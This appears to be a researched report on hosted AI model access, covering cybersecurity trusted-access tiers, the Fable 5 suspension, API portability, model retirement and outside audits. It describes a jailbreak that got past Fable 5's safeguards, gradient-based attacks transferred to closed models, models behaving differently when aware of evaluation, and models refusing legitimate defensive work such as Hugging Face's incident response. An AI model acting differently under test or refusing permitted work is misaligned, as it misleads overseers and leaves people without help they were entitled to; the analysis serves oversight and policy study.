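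A provider can reasonably refuse every flagged request in this example, since this would wrongly block only one honest request in a thousand. But if it closed an account after a single flag, it would ban about ten honest customers for every attacker. Waiting for several flags before closing an account would reduce these mistaken bans. An honest customer who sends 1,000 ordinary requests can expect one false alarm, but would have only about a 0.4% chance of five or more if the errors were independent.

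For some customers, the classifier's mistakes aren't independent. A security engineer's job is to look for flaws in software, so the classifier may wrongly flag the engineer's requests every day. Counting flags would make this engineer look like one of the worst offenders on the service. A better classifier might not help if the engineer's requests are the same as an attacker's.

To review an account's history, the provider must also keep it. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that this had "real costs" for its relations with customers.

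### Trusted access at OpenAI

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, it added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

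OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to a request depends on the user's access tier. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Standard GPT‑5.5 refuses or offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw. With trusted access, the model writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

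The user then asks to run the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group of people who protect critical infrastructure, writes a program for attacking the site and tests it on a local server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary model.

Vetting may establish that the user making such a request works for a security company, but not that the website's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI prohibits attacks on other people's systems and monitors for misuse. It accepts that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

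*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts them to approved uses, monitors them and requires legal declarations. From September, individual members also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that prevents a thief from getting in with a stolen password alone. Protecting accounts matters more as the programme grows, because anyone who takes over a vetted account can use everything its owner can.

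OpenAI measured how often each model responded to requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals. A provider that wants to help this group therefore has to train a separate model. But these are some of the riskiest requests a defender could make, and the figures are weak evidence about everyday work such as reviewing code, for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue. They also come from OpenAI's own test, which counted whether the model responded, not how good the response was.

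Some outside evidence suggests that the specialised model is useful. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reported them to Google, which fixed one that it rated high severity.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access more tightly when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave access to launch partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and then to more than 40 other organisations. R&D World (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 50, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Organisations like these are easier to vet than unknown individuals and have much more to lose if an employee misuses the model.

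After one month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before, according to CyberScoop. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarms less of a problem than those of human testers. With the model's help, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World.

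Mozilla's figure is more useful than the total of 10,000, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. The results are good evidence that defenders gained from having the model first. It is harder to estimate how much harm the restriction prevented, since that depends on what attackers would have done with the same model.

### GPT-6 Astra and wrongly blocked work

OpenAI used both methods with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It released the model to the public but reserved the most advanced cybersecurity skills for a small group. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public could use the model for defensive tasks such as code review, but OpenAI blocked requests to create exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that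 the testers with full access included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the public model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't the failure rate for ordinary users, because the tests were deliberate attacks. An attacker who made eight independent attempts at that rate would have about an even chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once, but would still have to avoid the classifiers and a ban.

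OpenAI expected these safeguards to disrupt honest users' work more than it ultimately wanted. They could interrupt tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, especially when an agent runs for a long time. If OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops and could be left half finished.

Frontier models were already refusing a large share of requests from many cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into its computers. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but they refused, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

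The case shows that a false alarm can do much more harm than a few seconds of annoyance. A trusted-access programme solves this problem only for people who join before they need it, because a small company under attack has no time to apply.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive, issued under export controls, that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

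Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the directive didn't cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality. Better identity checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but would also have made it easy to exclude everyone else.

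The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that this wasn't dangerous. It said that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

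Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. The company said the directive gave no details of the security concern. Others could at least check the company's tests on other models, and Amazon's researchers, who had the original report, took part in the review.

Anthropic corrected the fault without changing the model. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and the model returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

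This correction inconvenienced honest users, because the new classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had already been blocking many of these on Fable 5 on purpose. It sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only these requests and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the technique Amazon found falls within it.

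If that is right, the safeguards worked as intended and the government withdrew a model over a minor breach. But officials had no agreed way to tell a minor breach from a serious one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same work.

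### Government leverage over hosted models

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed a much milder order. It asked developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World reports that the order calls this a "voluntary framework". The order applies to models with advanced cybersecurity skills, as measured by a classified test, and the administration decides which models qualify.

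Early access gives the government information, and perhaps time to persuade a company to delay a release. The directive went further by making Anthropic withdraw a model it had already released, and Anthropic complied the same day. It later had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well, so the suspension reached customers who had never dealt with Anthropic directly.

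An order like this would have achieved little if the model's weights had been public, because the foreign users it was meant to exclude could have kept running their own copies. Hosting therefore gives power to the government with authority over the developer, as well as to the developer.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued work the company had been doing for nearly two years, so it isn't clear how much it conceded because of the directive. But a government that can switch off a company's best product negotiates from a strong position, even if the arrangement is officially voluntary.

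### Concentrated power

The controls that stop a criminal can also shut out a competitor, a critic or the citizens of another country. In 2026, a few companies decided which defenders could use the most capable tools for finding software flaws, and they had a commercial interest in the decision. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, while choosing who gets the least restricted versions. A security company that doesn't get access may fall behind rivals that do, even if its staff are just as trustworthy.

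Defenders of hosting can reply with Shevlane's point that publishing the weights gives the public no say over how others use a model. If somebody needs to be able to stop dangerous uses, it is better to govern that power with rules than to give it up. Companies can also share the benefits more widely without publishing the weights, as OpenAI did by admitting thousands of individuals to its programme.

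This reply is strong for a model that could do serious damage, but it holds only if the rules exist. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the Fable 5 directive did not meet this standard. Anthropic says it received a letter with no detailed reasons and had to remove its product within hours.

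Companies should meet the same standard. A defender turned away by OpenAI or Anthropic needs clear criteria and a reason as much as Anthropic did in June. An independent body could hear appeals and check whether the companies treat employees of competitors and partners alike. The scoring system for jailbreaks could help make decisions consistent, but large AI and cloud companies are drafting it, so others should examine whether it favors those companies over the people who depend on them.

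Even with good rules in the United States, a foreign customer such as a German hospital could lose access to a hosted model because of an American decision that it had no say in and might be unable to appeal. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier or by running a less capable model on its own computers.

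## Does hosted access standardise AI systems?

A German hospital that keeps a second AI supplier in case it loses the first can switch quickly only if its software works with both. Ideally, the two services would accept the same requests and give equally good answers, but make different mistakes. Companies have made the most progress on getting their services to accept the same requests.

### A stable format over a changing system

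An API format specifies the fields in a request and a reply, such as the model's name, the conversation and the list of tools. The provider decides everything else. It can move the model to new chips, compress its weights, replace a classifier or retrain the model, and the airline's code will still run. The provider can therefore improve the service overnight without any work from customers, who may also not notice if it gets worse.

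Customers are also reluctant to leave a provider once they have written code for its format. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* reports that more than 1.1 million public projects on the site use a software library for calling language models, 178% more than a year earlier. A new provider with its own format has to persuade developers like these to rewrite part of their programs. If it accepts OpenAI's format, they may only have to change a web address, an API key and a model name. OpenAI had been selling access since 2020, so rivals had good reason to copy its format.

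LLM-Rosetta, a program that converts requests from one format to another, describes OpenAI's Chat Completions as the most widely adopted.

| Format | Company | How it is organised |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | OpenAI | A list of messages labelled by role, including the system prompt |
| Responses | OpenAI | A list of items, which can be messages, tool calls or reasoning |
| Open Responses | OpenAI and partners | A public specification built on Responses |
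| Messages | Anthropic | A list of messages, with the system prompt in a separate field |
| GenAI | Google | The model's name goes in the web address |

Software can convert most of these differences automatically. LLM-Rosetta even uses the same converter for Responses and Open Responses.

### Attempts at a common specification

OpenAI released the Open Responses API format in January 2026 so that developers could write code once and use it with many providers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* lists Vercel, Hugging Face, LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM among its supporters. These supporters mostly help people use other organisations' models, so a single format saves them work. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had their own format at the time. The Decoder notes that OpenAI would benefit if its competitors had to adapt to its approach.

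There is less evidence that people use the specification. Ecosyste.ms' *openresponses* recorded 706 stars on the project's GitHub page about two weeks after its creation, but stars are a kind of bookmark and show interest rather than use. Mozilla.ai's *Responses* describes a library that supports the specification but returns one type of object for OpenAI's service and another for other compliant services.

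No standards body has adopted a common format either. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls OpenAI's Responses format a "de facto standard", but the IETF has not adopted the draft as a standard.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, has spread much further. In December 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported over 97 million monthly downloads of its software libraries and 10,000 active servers. These are the project's own figures, and one developer's automated systems may download the same library many times. Support from Anthropic's competitors is better evidence of adoption. The protocol already worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as well as Anthropic's Claude.

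Anthropic, which created the protocol, donated it that month to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed founding projects. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 more members and a new chair for its governing board. The donation means that Anthropic's competitors no longer have to rely on a standard owned by a rival. The daily work on the protocol changed less, since Anthropic said that the governance model would stay the same.

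Commercial incentives may explain why the tool standard spread faster. Every model provider gains when more tools work with its model. A common request format helps a provider attract customers but also makes it easier for them to leave.

### What resists standardisation

Two companies' search tools can return different pages even when both describe the search in a common format. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that Open Responses distinguishes tools that the provider runs from those that the customer runs. According to Briefly's piece of the same title, providers can also add their own item types and control how reasoning appears. This flexibility makes the specification easier to adopt, but a provider could comply with it and still return encrypted reasoning that no other company can read.

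Prompt caches aren't portable either. They store results calculated with one model's weights, so they are useless to a model with different weights.

Some customers also store their conversations on the provider's servers. skills.sh's *Open Responses* explains that a request can give the identifier of an earlier response instead of repeating the whole conversation. A new provider wouldn't have the text behind that identifier. In September 2026, OpenAI began a public test of an Agents API that takes over more of the customer's work. According to *Laidiena piezīmes*, OpenAI's release notes in Latvian, the company manages the agent's sessions, compresses long conversations and recovers from failures. Customers don't have to build these functions themselves, but they would have to replace them if they changed provider.

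### Moving the airline's assistant

Suppose the airline moves its assistant from OpenAI to Anthropic.

| Part of the assistant | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Code for finding flights and changing bookings | Carries over, with new tool definitions |
| Hotel company's MCP server | Carries over, but the airline has to set up the connection again |
| System prompt | The text carries over, but may work less well with the new model |
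| Visible conversations | Carry over after conversion, if the airline kept copies |
| Encrypted reasoning | Lost, because Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's key |
| Web search | Replaced by Anthropic's tool, which may find different pages |
| Cached prompt | Lost, so the first requests are slower |
| Fine-tuned model | Lost, because the altered weights stay with OpenAI |
| Access to restricted capabilities | Lost, unless Anthropic approves the airline too |

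Some settings will also fail. Many developers adjust the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. The API would therefore reject a request with a different temperature even if a converter had put it in the right format.

The missing reasoning matters most in the middle of a task. If the airline switched providers after the assistant had found Saturday flights but before it changed the booking, the new model would receive the list of flights without the old model's reasons for preferring one. The airline can avoid this by finishing current conversations with OpenAI and starting new ones with Anthropic, unless a government order cuts off OpenAI without warning.

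The airline needs its own test cases, such as past requests with the correct result for each, to check whether the system prompt still works, and it should keep them on its own computers. OpenAI plans to close its hosted testing service, its store of reusable prompts and its Agent Builder on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them have to move their work even if they stay with OpenAI. OpenAI recommends that customers put the prompts in their own code, which will also make them easier to move to another provider.

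### Version names and retirement dates

Customers who stay with one provider still have to change models. A dated model name in a request, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to replace with another. An undated name, such as gpt-5, can later point to a newer snapshot. Using the undated name saves work, but the airline's assistant might start to behave differently even though the airline has changed nothing.

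A dated name postpones this problem until the provider retires the snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the undated name gpt-5-mini would survive the shutdown of its dated version. OpenAI's current schedule ends both on 11 December 2026, along with both names for GPT-5. The schedule quoted in the thread listed GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but the current one lists GPT-6.1 Sol, so a business that moved promptly may soon face another round of tests.

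| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI can retire a model with less than its six-month minimum notice for safety or legal reasons. It also gives only three months' notice for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, without explaining why the minimum doesn't apply. Anthropic's retirement dates cover its own platform and some partners, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own, so the same model can be retired at different times on different services.

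These models don't last long by the standards of business software. GPT-5's first snapshot will have been available for about 16 months when it is retired, and Claude Opus 4.1 lasted a year. A hospital that needs six months to test new software couldn't finish within Anthropic's notice period. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation company Make warned its customers that any workflow using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date.

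Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has promised to preserve the old weights and hopes to make past models available again, but customers can't run the stored weights themselves. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it as long as they have suitable hardware.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and instructed the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version did not follow the instruction and output only yes or no. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

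Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many people took it to prove. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Cheaper training afterwards affects how it responds, so it may still have an ability that a particular prompt no longer brings out. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the study's coding test, which failed GPT-4 for adding explanatory text around its programs and never checked whether the programs were correct.

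The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". This suggests that neither model could tell whether a number was prime.

But the 84.0% comes from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so more than half were probably even. The March model could recognise easy composites like these and still fail on those without small factors.

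The criticism about ability still stands, because a different prompt might have made the June model reason again. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, that doesn't help a business whose prompt has stopped working. The study also compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it shows what can happen when a customer moves to a new version, but not that a provider secretly changed an old one.

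### Newer measurements of silent changes

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in hosted models whose names stayed the same. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, they compared the averages of neighbouring groups of 24 responses and flagged only unusually large shifts.

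In a little over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, but flagged a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The method requires probabilities that many services don't return, and the sample included no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google.

It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

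Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They searched for prompts where two first tokens were almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model would make one of them appear every time. When two tokens are exactly equally likely, three replies will all begin with the same one a quarter of the time by chance, so the researchers used up to five prompts for each endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

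Over 23 days, they detected changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who didn't read the log could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had been replaced.

Both samples consisted mostly of open-weight models hosted by other companies, so they provide little evidence about how often frontier developers change their own snapshots, though the zero for OpenAI is somewhat reassuring. The samples also show that open weights don't guarantee stable behaviour to someone who rents the model, because the host can replace it as easily as a developer can replace a closed one. A customer who wants to be sure of getting the same model every time has to run the weights themselves.

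### Shared mistakes

Suppose 20 companies are hiring for the same kind of job, and each interviews a quarter of its applicants. If the companies chose independently and at random, someone who applied to all 20 would have only a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of being rejected by every one. If they all ranked the same applicants with the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. A good applicant whom the model ranked too low would be rejected by all 20 companies. Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture.

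Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate résumés and then simulated this kind of hiring. Even when each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected.

The researchers also examined answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

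| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when different companies had built them. On Helm, when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety.

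Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models will agree on them more often than random guessing would predict. If the official answer to a question is itself wrong, good models will also be marked wrong together for giving the right one. The agreement therefore overstates how much the models share a flaw, but it is still a reason for caution when using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

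Monoculture also had some benefits in the hiring simulation. When the number of jobs was fixed, firms that shared a model made offers to the same people, who could then choose the employer they liked best. People who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage, because applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. But the firms were less likely to hire the best candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each company, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than variety.

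### How much of this is due to hosting?

The Hugging Face results suggest that hosting isn't the main cause of shared mistakes. All 349 of those models were open-weight, yet they gave the same wrong answer more than three times as often as random guessing would predict. The rate on Helm, which includes many closed models, was higher at 60%, but Helm's questions have fewer possible answers, so wrong answers match more often by chance. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is complete agreement, the Hugging Face models score (0.423 − 0.127) / (1 − 0.127), or about 0.34, and the Helm models about 0.40. The two sets of models also differ in accuracy, which could explain the remaining gap, so the comparison doesn't show that hosted models share more mistakes.

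An open-weight model that thousands of companies download could produce the same monoculture as a popular API. Companies can fine-tune their copies, but the copies may remain similar. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answers more often than models with different architectures.

Hosting makes some failures affect everyone at once. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Those bugs weren't in the weights, so separate copies on customers' own machines wouldn't all have had them. If the provider retires a model or a government suspends it, every customer loses access at once, but repairs also reach every customer at once.

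If the German hospital lost access to its hosted supplier, it could switch to a second one or to a model on its own computers. But the backup model might make the same mistakes as the first, so it would not necessarily protect patients from them. The hospital could check for shared mistakes by giving both models the same past cases and counting how often they give the same wrong answer.

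## How can outsiders examine a model they cannot open?

Any customer can run the hospital's comparison because it needs only the models' answers. But it can't show why the two models make the same mistakes or what they would do with an unfamiliar case. To find that out, researchers need access that providers don't normally sell.

### What each level of access can settle

| Access | What the researcher gets | A question it can settle that the row above cannot |
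|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text of the replies | Does the model give dangerous instructions in response to any of these 1,000 requests? |
| Logits and fine-tuning | Scores for possible next tokens, and a way to train the model further | Does the model still have an ability that it has learned to refuse to use? |
| Reasoning | The raw text the model writes before answering | Before it behaved well, did the model write that it was probably being tested? |
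| Activations and weights | The numbers inside the model, and the power to change them | Does switching off one part of the model stop the behaviour? |
| Training records | Data, code, rewards and earlier versions of the model | Did training reward the behaviour? |

Some of these questions can be answered clearly only when the answer is yes. If a little fine-tuning makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the model already had the knowledge. A failed attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because the researcher may have done the fine-tuning badly.

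A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones, because a researcher could read the training records without ever using the model. Experts also disagree about what to call the levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls answers-only access "black-box", partial access "grey-box" and full access "white-box", and counts fine-tuning as white-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British security think tank RUSI, uses the same three terms but counts fine-tuning as grey-box. A company's promise to give an auditor grey-box access may therefore or may not include fine-tuning. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", but the code doesn't define the term.

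### The argument over answers-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that answers alone can't support a rigorous audit, mainly because there are too many possible requests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A single dangerous answer proves that a model can fail, but an auditor can't rule out failure by collecting safe ones. If an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. This result is little help in predicting how often an attacker would succeed, because attackers don't choose requests at random.

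An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate a gradient, which measures how a small change to each number in the model's input would affect its output, and follow it step by step towards a prompt that breaks the safeguards. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so someone typing ordinary questions would be very unlikely to find them. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from using this method on an open-weight model and then trying the same prompts on the closed one.

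A model's answers don't show whether the model or a separate classifier refused a request, and a model that depends on a classifier could be dangerous wherever it runs without one. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes regulators or the public trust a system they should examine more closely.

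*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more credit to answers-only audits, treating them as the necessary minimum because they provide concrete evidence about a particular system, work for any design and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also says that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which now looks doubtful. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

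Developers reply that deeper access could expose their trade secrets or let the model itself leak, as happened in 2023 after Meta shared a model with researchers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that auditors can work with the weights without taking a copy. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's staff.

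A developer may also fear that an auditor will find poor safety practices, which could damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. One way to distinguish this fear from a fear of leaks is to offer an arrangement that prevents leaks and see whether the developer still refuses.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. A model's answers alone can be enough to show that it can do something dangerous. They are much weaker evidence that it won't, which is usually what a developer wants to claim before a release.

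### What researchers said they needed

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) studied the access that safety researchers used and wanted. Bucknall and Trager collected 30 papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 36 others that cited those 30. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

| How researchers reached the model | All 66 papers | 18 academic papers |
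|---|---|---|
| Their own organisation had built it | 32 | 1 |
| Open-weight model | 22 | 10 |
| API | 6 | 5 |
| A mixture | 6 | 2 |

None of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) or the 19 on alignment (which aims to make models behave as people intend) relied on an API alone. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation did, because testing a model's behaviour often requires only its answers.

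The search began with papers from AI developers, so it probably overstates how much safety research takes place inside them. But this bias doesn't easily explain the contrast with the academic papers, which the interviews also support. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project. Open-weight models weren't always a substitute, because some abilities appeared only in the largest models, which were closed.

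Eight interviewees complained that they lacked information about the models. In one case Bucknall and Trager describe, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way. In another, researchers dropped a comparison between two of OpenAI's model families because they couldn't tell whether the underlying models were the same.

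Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that would give trusted researchers access to logits, fine-tuning, stable model versions, details of how the developer trained each model, and sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. They wrote before providers began hiding their models' reasoning, and their list doesn't include access to it. A research API designed today would need to provide that access too.

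### Running an auditor's code beside the weights

A more ambitious interface would let auditors run their own programs on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access", because the auditor can perform almost any calculation on the model but can't copy the weights.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. The auditor could proceed as follows:

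1. The developer supplies a mock model with the same structure as the real one but worthless weights, and the auditor uses it to write and debug a program.
2. The program feeds in 2,000 conversations, half in which the user mentions being conservative and half in which the user mentions being liberal, and records the activations at a chosen layer.
3. It trains a small classifier on 1,500 of the conversations to guess the user's politics from the activations, and tests it on the other 500.
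4. The developer checks what the program will return, then runs it beside the real weights on a machine with no outside connection.
5. The auditor receives one number, the classifier's accuracy.

An accuracy near 50%, which is no better than guessing, would suggest that this layer doesn't represent the user's politics in a form the classifier can detect. The same result with better classifiers and at other layers would be stronger evidence against political flattery than any list of even-handed answers. An accuracy of 95% would show that the model has the information, but not that the information affects its answers. To test that, the auditor could submit a second program that removes the information from the activations and checks whether the answers change.

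The auditor never sees the activations or the weights. If each run could return at most one megabyte, copying a one-terabyte model would take at least a million runs. But even a small result can reveal a secret detail such as the model's hidden size, and Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. The developer therefore has to be able to refuse to run a program, and Casper and colleagues suggest having a third party settle disputes about refusals.

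This arrangement also lets the developer cheat. The developer sees the auditor's tests before they run, so it could train the model to pass them, or it could run the auditor's program on a different model. The auditor can make training for the tests harder by keeping the test conversations secret until the last moment, but can't rule out a different model without independent proof of which weights the program used.

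### Secure rooms

Auditors can work faster if they use the model in a secure room in the developer's building, on machines they can't remove data from. When they see a strange result, they can immediately try something else. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit sites in person.

Physical security doesn't stop auditors from remembering what they see, so legal safeguards are also needed. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow common standards, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues aren't sure that, without similar rules for AI, companies could hold visiting auditors to their promises as effectively as they hold their own employees.

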